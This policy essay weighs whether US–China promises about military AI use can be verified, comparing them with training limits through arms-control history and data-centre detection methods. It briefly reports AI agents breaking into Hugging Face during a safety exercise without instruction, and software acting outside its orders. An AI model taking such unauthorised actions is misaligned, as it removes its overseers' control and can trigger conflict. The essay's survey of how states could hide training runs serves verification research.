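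*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites a precedent that comes closer to creating evidence. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured an underground nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. The two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests in 1974 and had argued about how to measure them ever since. The treaty took effect in 1990, with new verification rules.

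*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes from this history that, with substantial preparation, verifying rules on AI would be about as difficult as problems that nuclear inspectors have already solved. States would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up an incomplete system early, with legal powers to close the gaps once they were willing.

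The INF case shows that a refusal to admit inspectors can end. It is weaker evidence about why, because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the refusal and the treaty and wanted better relations with the West. It also provides little evidence about whether promises about purpose can be checked. The treaty banned the missiles outright, so one hidden missile was a violation whatever its owner meant to do with it. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a ban on a type of system, not a condition on how officers use it.

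### The sceptic's replies

The scheme depends on consent. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that without political will, AI computation will remain largely unverifiable. They could argue that verification makes consent more likely. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said he didn't know whether the United States would pause development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. Equipment that could show whether China had paused would remove one reason to refuse.

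The sceptic's objection that some governments don't want their compliance checked applies equally to training limits, so it doesn't show that promises about use are weaker. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that mutual warning about training runs appeals to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become lasting dominance. A state hoping for such dominance would rather hide its work. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors can. But a state may refuse for other reasons. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared they would reveal secrets about his security services, which foreign powers could use to attack his regime.

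The time needed is a more practical problem. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take years to spread. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round both kinds until research advances. Sixteen months after those two papers, Shih and colleagues still say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

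The institutions that would check these promises are also limited. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the main US federal testing centre at $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no single specialised body, and several ministries and agencies share supervision. The sceptic can fairly conclude that no one will verify the Shenzhen understanding for years, even if its terms become clear. But this does not show that promises about use are "weak by nature", because governments can fix a lack of money and engineers.

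Access to sensitive sites is harder to fix. The monitored state has to let its rival's equipment into buildings where its own army runs computations, and the equipment might do more than it should. Harack and colleagues admit that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so they propose simple devices that both states make together in older types of factory. They also advise governments to keep AI hardware away from weapons and other secret equipment, and call for research on monitored data centres in containers, which an army could move to undisclosed places. These ideas address the fear of exposure fairly well for a data centre, but they help less with a promise about human approval, because approval happens in a command post and the army would have to let some evidence out of there too.

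The group itself makes an exception for mobile weapons, which is why "Limited" appears in its table. An inspector could examine a drone to confirm that its software can't fire the weapon, but almost any detail of the design might help an enemy defeat the drone. An army could also deploy a permitted drone and have a program elsewhere send the command to fire. The drone would pass inspection even though no human was involved in firing, but it would depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. The owner could also load a different model the day after the software was inspected.

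The group considers rules on how an army uses a weapon the hardest of all to verify. In a 2013 proposal it discusses, by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, the army logs each engagement, hands over cryptographic hashes of the logs, and later opens the logs to neutral reviewers. The technology isn't speculative, but unless software can judge the logs without showing them to anyone, the reviewers will learn about the army's operations, people and equipment. Delaying the review by months or years would make that less dangerous, and might still deter an army that expected reviewers to judge hundreds of its strikes. But a government that feared a single surprise attack would need the evidence before the attack.

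## The view that a promise about use can hold with little checking

People who hold this view think monitoring equipment, sealed records and delayed reviews are useful for catching a state that cheats, but often unnecessary because the state may have little reason to cheat. Coe and Vaynman's inequality allows for a deal that holds with almost no detection, provided that breaking it brings little gain. Several things can make cheating less attractive. Keeping the promise may suit both sides, or each may expect the other to answer a breach in kind. A government caught breaking its word may lose support at home and trust abroad. An army that has written the promise into its orders, and trained people to follow them, may keep it as a matter of routine.

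For more than a century, states have made promises about how they fight, mostly without inspectors, so there is plenty of history to test the view on. The effect of these promises is harder to determine, because a state that kept one may have intended to act that way anyway.

### Rules that enforce themselves

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that arms control doesn't require a treaty and can include informal understandings, or restraint that one side keeps up only as long as the other does. During the Korean War, for example, American bombers didn't attack airfields across the Chinese border and Communist aircraft didn't attack American bases in Japan, although nobody had signed anything. Schelling later explained why such limits tend to be simple. Enemies who can't negotiate can still both settle on "no gas", whereas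 "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made a related case about formal treaties in *On Compliance* (1993). They expected states to keep most of their agreements because governments negotiate terms that suit them, officials follow the rules as routine, and states feel some obligation to do what they signed. They thought states fell short more often because of vague wording, a lack of means, or the time needed to change than because of deliberate cheating. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that a good record of compliance may only show that states sign agreements that require little of them. A state can comply perfectly with a treaty that requires only what it already planned to do, but such a treaty has no effect on its behavior. This objection applies to every case in this section.

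The political scientist James Morrow gives the most systematic account of promises about war. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), he starts from the fact that countries at war have no higher authority to appeal to, so a rule lasts only if they enforce it on each other. In game theory terms, it must be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its conduct, given what the other is doing, and each expects the other to behave that way. A public treaty helps by settling what both sides should expect.

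Morrow tested this on the wars of the twentieth century, rating how well each side kept the rules in areas such as chemical weapons, prisoners, civilians and fighting at sea. Of 947 cases, he rated 41% as full compliance, 32% as high, 21% as low and 6% as noncompliance. The two sides in a war tended to behave alike. Their ratings differed by at most one level in over 90% of the cases he compared. One side rarely held back when the other committed frequent, serious violations, and when it did, it often had no means of retaliating.

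Compliance depended more on the subject of the rule than on anything else Morrow measured. Rules on chemical and biological weapons had the best record, and rules on the treatment of civilians had the worst. Morrow explains this by who is able to break the rule. A soldier can't use gas unless his commanders issue it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian. When individuals break a rule against orders, the other side can't easily tell whether their government has abandoned it, and reprisals can turn into a feud that neither government chose. Training and military discipline therefore affect an army's conduct and also make its intentions easier for the enemy to read.

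Ratifying a treaty made little difference by itself. But when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, each responded more strongly to the other's violations (by 28% to 162%, depending on the comparison), and full compliance became somewhat more likely. Democracies behaved better when they had ratified a treaty, while for other governments ratification changed little unless the other side had ratified too.

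Morrow says he can't tell from his data how often the fear of retaliation prevented a violation, since two armies that both obey a rule might have restrained themselves anyway. His chemical and biological figures also include standard ratings, all in the top two levels of compliance, for sides whose conduct he had no information about. Assuming compliance without information is probably reasonable for gas, which is hard to use on any scale without somebody noticing, but it would be a poor assumption about AI.

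### Why some weapons bans held

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, draw on the same history to ask which limits might work for military AI. They argue that states deciding whether they want a limit weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, and usually give more weight to its value. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but governments have been much readier to give up gas because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful to them. Whether states can keep a limit depends on how clear it is, whether armies can comply, whether each side can see what the other is doing, and how many countries have to join.

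Complete bans have held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before the First World War, states accepted rules that a submarine must surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried to comply at first, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship, and the rule collapsed. Limits on bombing cities also failed. Britain and Germany began the Second World War attacking only military targets, each fearing retaliation. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain then bombed Berlin, and Hitler ordered the Blitz.

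At least one promise about use has held so far. A 1995 protocol forbids lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It sets no limit on a laser's power, so it depends on what the designers intended. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a 2022 report by Lamberth and Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, says the agreement has no formal verification and credits its success partly to its narrowness, since armies can still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. The protocol shows that states can keep a rule about purpose without inspectors, at least when they lose little by keeping it.

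Legal form seems to matter less than people expect. Lamberth and Scharre note that states have broken binding treaties in wartime, while some unwritten restraint has lasted, such as the American and Soviet reluctance to deploy anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. So the lack of a text doesn't by itself mean the Shenzhen understanding will fail.

### Gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It did not ban making or storing them, and it created no inspectors. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it, so for them it was a promise not to use these weapons first. Watts (2009), in *Reciprocity and the Law of War*, finds the same logic throughout the law of war, where rules developed as obligations between parties that had accepted the same commitments, and a party could suspend them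 when the other side broke them.

The Protocol's great success came in Europe during the Second World War, when Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all had gas but didn't use it on each other's armies, even when they were losing. Nazi Germany murdered Jews and other prisoners with gas on an enormous scale but, as CNAS puts it, never used it against powers that could retaliate in kind.

The United States is the best evidence that the Geneva Protocol was not what kept gas off Europe's battlefields in the Second World War. It signed in 1925 but did not ratify until 1975, so it was not bound during the war. It still didn't use gas, and President Roosevelt announced in 1943 that it would do so only in reply. Fear of retaliation, and generals' doubts about a weapon that slowed their own troops, would probably have prevented its use there without a treaty. The Protocol did supply a simple line,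 which Morrow and Schelling would both consider valuable, but it is hard to find a commander who wanted to use gas in Europe and held back because his government had signed.

Where the victim could not reply, states broke the rule repeatedly.

| War | Who used gas | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Italy | Red Cross doctors treated the burns, and Emperor Haile Selassie described the attacks to the League of Nations |
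| China, 1937–45 | Japan, which had signed but not ratified | Chinese reports and complaints to the League |
| Yemen, 1960s | Egypt | Journalists, and Red Cross doctors who examined victims |
| Iran, 1983–88 | Iraq | Iranian casualties treated in European hospitals, and specialists sent by the UN from 1984 |
| Syria, 2013 | The Syrian government, which denied it | Videos of the victims, and UN inspectors who found sarin but had no mandate to say who fired it |

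(Syria's was a civil war, which a treaty between states doesn't clearly cover.)

The injuries to victims' lungs and skin showed that Italy and Iraq had used gas, so no inspector had to visit their arsenals. The UN Security Council condemned Iraq's use of gas in 1986, after UN specialists had confirmed it, but Iraq kept using it and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja two years later. Better verification would not have saved them, because the Council already knew Iraq was using gas and failed to stop it.

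Stockpiles were much harder to see than attacks, so the Geneva Protocol's ban on use was easier to check than a ban on possession would have been. During the Second World War, German factories produced thousands of tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent, and the Allies discovered what it was only when they captured shells in 1945. If the Protocol had banned possession, Germany could have broken it for years without the Allies knowing.

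The use of gas was easier to check than factories and stockpiles, even though use is fleeting and factories and stockpiles stay put. So if promises about use are harder to verify for AI than limits on training or release, the reason must be something particular to how states use AI. I would look at whether the other side feels the effects.

### Germs

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, instead banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Like the Protocol, it had no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

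The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, expanded its weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. It had gone unproven for most of two decades, even though it was a large, permanent operation with buildings, staff and a fatal accident.

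The Soviet Union broke its promise not to possess these weapons, but it appears to have kept its older promise not to use them, since there is no confirmed case of its forces using them in war during that time. No inspectors checked either promise. The difference was that a germ attack would have invited retaliation, possibly nuclear, while hidden production did not.

The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, so the treaty doesn't explain American restraint either. But the lack of checking did some harm. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former sites in 1991 and found no programme. An inspection that cleared the United States fifteen years earlier might not have stopped the Soviet programme,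 but it would have removed one excuse for it.

### No first use

On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. No one verifies this promise, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could, because it concerns a decision a leader would make in a crisis. In that respect, it resembles the Shenzhen understanding more than any other case here does.

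China has kept its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but no state has used one since 1945, including the United States, which has never made such a promise. We therefore can't tell from this record whether China held back because of its pledge or because it feared nuclear retaliation. The open question is whether China's rivals believe the pledge.

People who believe China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first point out that for decades the country kept a small arsenal, with warheads stored apart from their missiles, which suits a state that plans to strike only in retaliation. Doubters point to the fields of new missile silos and to the Pentagon's estimate that China had more than 600 warheads by 2024. They also ask whether China's leaders would still feel bound by the promise if conventional bombs were destroying their nuclear forces. The build-up doesn't settle the matter,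 because a state that meant to keep the promise would also want a larger arsenal that could survive an attack.

*When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Narang and Michelini, 2024) compares how adversaries received the Soviet, Chinese and Indian no-first-use pledges. It finds that rivals believe such a pledge only if relations are already fairly benign or if the state's military has no ability to strike them first. Either condition would reassure a rival without any pledge. The usual cautionary example is the Soviet Union's 1982 pledge. Soviet military leaders secretly kept their existing doctrine, according to Gural's essay *Declaratory Policy and Nuclear Competition* (University of Notre Dame).

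If the finding carries over to AI, the United States and China will believe each other's promises about human control only if they already trust each other, or if each can see that the other's forces can't act without a human. They don't have that trust now. The second condition is harder to meet than it was with warheads, because fitting a warhead stored in a separate building takes hours, while removing a human approval step from software may take seconds.

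### Commercial hacking

The closest precedent in its parties and its subject is the agreement on hacking that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made on 25 September 2015. Each promised that his government would not steal companies' intellectual property by hacking, or knowingly help others to do so, for economic advantage. The agreement still allowed ordinary espionage, so the promise was about purpose. The same break-in could be permitted spying or forbidden theft, depending on who received the files.

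Nine months later the security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), which covers 262 successful intrusions that the company saw between early 2013 and mid-2016. It attributed them to 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Of the 262 intrusions, 182 hit networks in the United States. China Watch Canada's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply* (2016) gives the monthly count as more than 60 in February 2013 and a handful in April 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% in two years and reported that China appeared to be keeping its pledge.

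FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and credits several causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private ends. *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016) reports that American intelligence officials largely agreed that the change was part of Xi's own effort. Security companies had exposed Chinese units by name. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, and in September 2015, days before Xi's visit, reports spread that Washington was preparing sanctions. The pledge looks more like a result of this pressure than the cause of the decline.

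The counts are also a limited measure of compliance because they cover only intrusions that FireEye could see, mostly at its own customers. Hackers who became stealthier would look like hackers who had stopped. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused. Between the agreement and June 2016, 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One had been collecting files on navigation software, which could serve a navy or a manufacturer. FireEye says such cases are hard to classify without seeing how the thieves use the data. In NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, an unnamed American official said the government was not ready to declare China fully compliant.

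In December 2018, in the middle of a trade war, the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and said that China was violating its 2015 commitment. China denied it. The pledge seems to have held best while Beijing wanted good relations and feared sanctions, and to have weakened when Beijing had less to lose by breaking it. That fits Talmadge and colleagues' finding about nuclear pledges, but one case in which the number of intrusions is disputed is weak evidence.

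Even so, the two governments could use evidence in their dispute over this promise. Investigators found the intruders' tools in the victims' networks and did not need to inspect any Chinese agency. Proving who was responsible took months or years, but that was soon enough to bring indictments for slow, repeated theft.

### Which of these conditions AI use shares

Some promises about AI use would be much like earlier promises that worked. The victim of a forbidden attack on its power grid would hold much of the evidence, as victims of gas attacks and hacking did. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how uncrewed ships behave near other vessels, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Sailors would see whether an approaching ship kept its distance, whatever software it ran.

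The Shenzhen understanding has fewer of these advantages. A soldier knows when he has been gassed, but the target of a strike can't tell whether an officer approved it. Lamberth and Scharre similarly conclude that an adversary probably couldn't observe a restriction on AI in nuclear command. Either country could retaliate for a breach by automating its own decisions, but that threat means little if the breach goes unseen.

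A line based on human involvement is also less clear than "no gas", because involvement is a matter of degree, whereas an army can say whether it has fired a gas shell.

Leaders' own interests favour keeping the promise, especially in its narrow form. A president loses little by insisting that a person decide whether to start a major operation, and has strong reasons to insist, since a machine that could start a war without him would take away his most important power. Officers have built careers on making these decisions, so they also have reason to keep them in human hands. Morrow's finding about centrally controlled weapons is encouraging here too, because few people are able to launch such an operation. But the narrow promise is also the one both governments would most likely keep without having made it. American policy already called for human control over nuclear decisions and for human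 judgment in the use of force.

The wider promise, that a human takes part in every military decision AI makes, would require armies to give up something they may want to keep. Hundreds of units would have to keep the promise under fire, when waiting for approval could mean losing a drone or a gun crew. It resembles the submarine rules more than the ban on gas. The submarine rules lasted until captains found that obeying them got their boats sunk.

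AI also adds a risk of accidental breach. The German crews who bombed London in 1940 had misread their position, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise had not been told to. A government could sincerely order its forces to keep humans in charge and still field software that acted outside its orders. The other side would see only the attack, and would have to decide quickly, with little information, whether the promise still held.

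Suspicion could do the same damage without any attack. A general who believes the enemy has removed its officers from the decision to fire, and can therefore fire several minutes sooner, has a reason to remove his own. With gas, each side could be fairly confident that the other hadn't started using it, because it would have known within hours. An army that suspects its enemy of automating command has no such reassurance, so it may break the promise in response to a breach that never happened.

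## How visible training runs and model releases are

A government that suspects its rival of automating military command has almost nothing to look at. If it suspects a forbidden training run, it can start with the data centre, which may draw as much electricity as a large city. People who prefer limits on training or release to promises about use rely on this contrast. The contrast is weaker than it first appears, because what happens inside a data centre is much harder to observe than the building itself.

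### From chip order to finished model

To train a leading model, a developer has to obtain chips, house them, power and cool them, run the job for weeks or months, and store the result. Each step leaves evidence with different people.

| Step | Evidence | Who could see it without the developer's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Sales, shipments, factory output | The chip maker and its government, customs officers, analysts who read company accounts |
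| Building | Cleared land, new roofs, permits | Anyone with satellite images, local officials |
| Power and cooling | Substations, generators, fans, heat | The grid operator, anyone with sharp enough images |
| Training | Power draw over time, traffic between chips, records | Spies and whistleblowers |
| Storing the model | A file | Spies and whistleblowers |

Nobody outside the industry has an exact count of the chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that measures the growth of AI, estimated the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip with about the same computing speed as the H200.) Epoch used financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) starts from 20.2 million chips produced and traces 15.7 million of them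 to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

A million chips is a small share of the total, but at 10^15 operations a second each, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a little over a day. They almost certainly aren't all in one place, though production records alone can't rule out a smaller hidden cluster.

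ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like banks' customer checks to know how China is using its computing power. Customer records would at least identify who has the chips.

Data centre construction is easier to follow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to reconstruct the history of a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. It dates the land clearing to October 2023, after an official ceremony. Analysts inferred that the first building was running by June 2025 from coloured smears on a satellite image. Moving fan blades leave these smears because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. In March 2026 the analysts saw water vapour above the same building's cooling towers, while a crane still stood over a second building. By May the second building had turning fans and cars parked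 outside. In August, with three buildings running, Epoch estimated that the site held 81,000 H100-equivalents and could supply its computing equipment with 170 megawatts.

So a rival watching Horinger would have had about twenty months' warning before the first building could run anything.

Rows of backup generators and a nearby substation help analysts tell a data centre from a warehouse. Cooling equipment gives the best outside measure of the data centre's size. Modern AI chips produce so much heat that the machinery for removing it usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where analysts can count the fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. From these Epoch predicted a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what the building's permit implied.

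The method doesn't always work well. Epoch once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can house tens of thousands of AI chips without having obvious fans outside. Epoch thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Independent trackers can also disagree. *Data Centers 2026*, by Data Center Richness, noted that Epoch expected Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

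The New Carlisle data center, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, is now the largest site that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Wisconsin site should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

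Computing capacity has grown even faster than power. Epoch AI put the record for a single site at 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and found that the record doubles about every seven months. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, which would give Colossus 2 more than a million H100-equivalents.

However, Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power. Its Huawei chips need about two and a half times as much electricity for the same computing capacity. If China trains on domestic chips, its runs should therefore be easier to see than American runs of the same size, at least until Huawei's chips become as energy-efficient as American ones.

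These successes may exaggerate how much an outsider could find if a state were trying to hide. Epoch finds many of its sites through company announcements and news reports, and even at Horinger it relied partly on a notice from the local government. Developers advertise their data centres to attract customers and investors, but a state breaking a training limit would stop advertising them. Epoch's coverage is also incomplete. When Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* appeared in November 2025, the database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated its coverage at 46%, with a range of 30% to 79%.

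### What a state can do without permission

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres or training runs. Five need little or no access to the suspected state: satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three would send inspectors to data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two would require chips to report their location or to signal when used for a forbidden purpose.

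The count of five is generous, because whistleblowing and energy monitoring both have limits. Whistleblowers need to reach somebody outside, and Wasil and colleagues accept that a determined state might prevent this. They propose regular in-person interviews, which the state would have to allow. Energy monitoring requires either spying on the grid or installing meters. Analysts could convert meter readings into a rough number of operations, but Wasil and colleagues expect this to catch only large violations.

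Customs data and financial intelligence reveal much more about a state that imports its chips than about one that makes its own, as China increasingly does.

Wasil and colleagues expect these methods to detect large infrastructure but to have difficulty with software violations or serious attempts at concealment. A state could disguise a site as another kind of heavy industry or divide the computing among smaller buildings. Wasil and colleagues give an example of evasion for each method and hope that the strengths of one will cover the weaknesses of another. They leave the exercises that would test this to future work.

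Larger sites are harder to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* considers facilities from 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Outsiders can't completely rule out a hidden facility even at the top of that range, though one that large would be difficult to hide. At the same power use per H100-equivalent as Epoch's Google and Huawei sites, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need roughly 120 to 210 megawatts. A site with 10,000 would need 12 to 21 megawatts, as hundreds of ordinary data centres do. Epoch says that sites below about 100 megawatts are harder to find, so a state could avoid much of the scrutiny from public trackers by keeping every building below that size. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better than public trackers, but nobody outside the agencies knows by how much.

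Governments could make monitoring from outside more reliable with few concessions. Several US–Soviet treaties forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites and other monitoring, or to conceal what the treaties covered. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, examined a set of arms control treaties and found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in agreements between two parties. Washington and Beijing could copy these clauses without admitting inspectors. A ban on concealment would also help with ambiguous evidence, because a disguised data centre would be a violation whatever its chips were doing.

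### What the building doesn't reveal

Outsiders can't tell from a satellite image what the chips are computing, and often they can't tell who is using them either.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) shows that outsiders can estimate a site's computing capacity without being sure who uses it. Epoch estimates 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents at the site, and lists four types of chip, all designed by Google. It names Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the user but marks the entry as speculative. This uncertainty remains even though the building belongs to an American company and is in a country with public permits. Epoch adds that companies can divide a site among several users and often keep the terms secret.

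Anyone who holds a finished model can count its weights and test its abilities, but the file doesn't record how many operations went into training it or which chips performed them. The Chinese company Meituan, for example, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* uses technical papers, supply-chain data and public statements to examine whether that is technically plausible, which is about as much as an outsider can establish.

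Large data centres have never been used solely for training, and they are increasingly used for inference, so seeing one is not enough to show that a country is training a model. *China's AI industry is moving from models to agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research arm of the state-owned carrier China Telecom expects inference to make up 80% of the country's computing market by 2029. Epoch rates the Horinger site at 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second. If four fifths of its chips served customers, the rest could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks at full speed, or in a few months at the efficiency of real training runs. From above, the site would look the same as if every chip served customers.

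A limit on the size of data centres would avoid this problem, because outsiders can see their size. But it would restrict the services that people want from the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training while preserving current, beneficial applications of AI. Under such an agreement the chips keep running, so each country must find out what its rival's chips are running. As MIRI's *Summary* observes, a state that claims to use its chips only for inference needs a way to show it.

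Wasil and colleagues think that even inspectors visiting a data centre would probably need its chips to keep activity logs before they could detect an unauthorised training run. Training limits therefore have an initial advantage over use commitments, but they run into a similar difficulty because forbidden and permitted jobs run in the same data centre.

The difficulty is smaller for training, because visible capacity limits how large a run can be. At full capacity, Horinger could perform about 4 × 10^26 operations in a month, so a rival could be confident that nobody had used it for a run of 10^28 operations. Capacity does not usefully limit forbidden uses that need only a few chips.

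### What is weakening the signature

Observing a data centre from outside reveals the most about training when a dangerous model requires a single very large job, run at a single very large site, that looks unlike any other work. Several developments are making each of these conditions less likely to hold.

Developers can spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run on 100,000 H100s divided among twenty data centres, each of which would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They thought a state determined to cheat could afford this even if the split made the run 30% more expensive. Slow connections limit the technique, because the sites must keep exchanging updates to the weights and chips sit idle while they wait.

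There is little evidence on how well training works when it is split between distant data centres. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post from an American data-centre contractor, repeats a claim in Chinese media that a network joining data centres in 40 cities reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single site. The network opened in December 2025. Introl calls the claim remarkable and adds "if validated". The claim concerns a purpose-built optical network that rivals know about, and may not apply to a covert run on ordinary lines. On the other hand, a satellite can't show whether two buildings are working together. Epoch AI groups buildings in its database by distance, usually within 10 kilometres, and accepts that they may not be networked.

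Better algorithms are shrinking training runs. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate, now a few years old, that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. In 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that changing the rule for adjusting a model's weights roughly halved the computation needed for training. In April 2026, in written testimony to the US House committee on competition with China, Chan described further Chinese work on efficiency, including designs that handle long documents with much less computation and memory.

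Chips also improve, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If chips and algorithms both kept improving at their estimated rates, the electricity needed to train a model of fixed ability would fall nearly fivefold every year, and a job that takes 100 megawatts now would take 6 in a little under two years. Epoch can usually find a site that draws 100 megawatts but would probably miss one that draws 6. The estimates are rough, and algorithms may not keep improving that quickly.

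Even as algorithms improve, the strongest models will probably continue to come from the largest sites, because a developer with more chips can use the same algorithms to train a better model. Compliance with a limit meant to slow the leading developers would therefore remain fairly visible. But a limit meant to keep a particular dangerous ability from existing anywhere would have to lower its threshold every year to cover smaller sites.

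In training by reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which takes about 80% of the time according to the documentation for OpenRLHF, an open-source tool for this kind of training. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argues that chips designed for inference have therefore become important for building leading models, as well as for serving them. The H20 is an Nvidia chip that the United States had mostly left out of its export controls.

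Developers now spend a great deal on this stage. xAI said in July 2025 that it had used more than ten times as much computation on it for Grok 4 as before. But the stage can also be small. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it had turned an existing model into R1, a strong reasoning model, for about $294,000 using 512 chips.

Reinforcement learning is also easier to distribute than ordinary training, since different machines can work on different attempts without communicating with each other. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights this way, using computers that contributors supplied from around the world. Although the project was public and the model was small by current standards, it suggests that a growing part of training could take place on the machines that serve customers, when demand is low, with only a small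 central cluster to adjust the weights. Drafters could make the FLOP limit count this work, but an outside observer would struggle to distinguish it from ordinary service. Whether measurements inside the data centre could do so is a question for inspection.

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, makes training runs even harder to detect. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a freely available model with 32 billion weights and trained it on 1,000 worked answers from one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The resulting model beat an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model on competition mathematics.

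The number makes the method look more impressive than it is, because Alibaba had already done the expensive training of the starting model, and the improvement was in a narrow field. Distillation alone can't produce a model better than the one it copies. But a state that had promised not to train large models could use it to get a fairly strong small one, and satellites wouldn't detect it.

The developer of a stronger model might be able to tell when another company is collecting its model's outputs for training. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. As with commercial hacking, the company that said it was targeted held the evidence.

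Finally, a developer can improve a finished model's results by letting it work longer on each question. In the same 2025 paper, Muennighoff and colleagues made their model continue whenever it would have stopped early, and its score on a mathematics contest rose from 50% to 57% with no further training. Larger gains take far more computation. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles within a fixed budget and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

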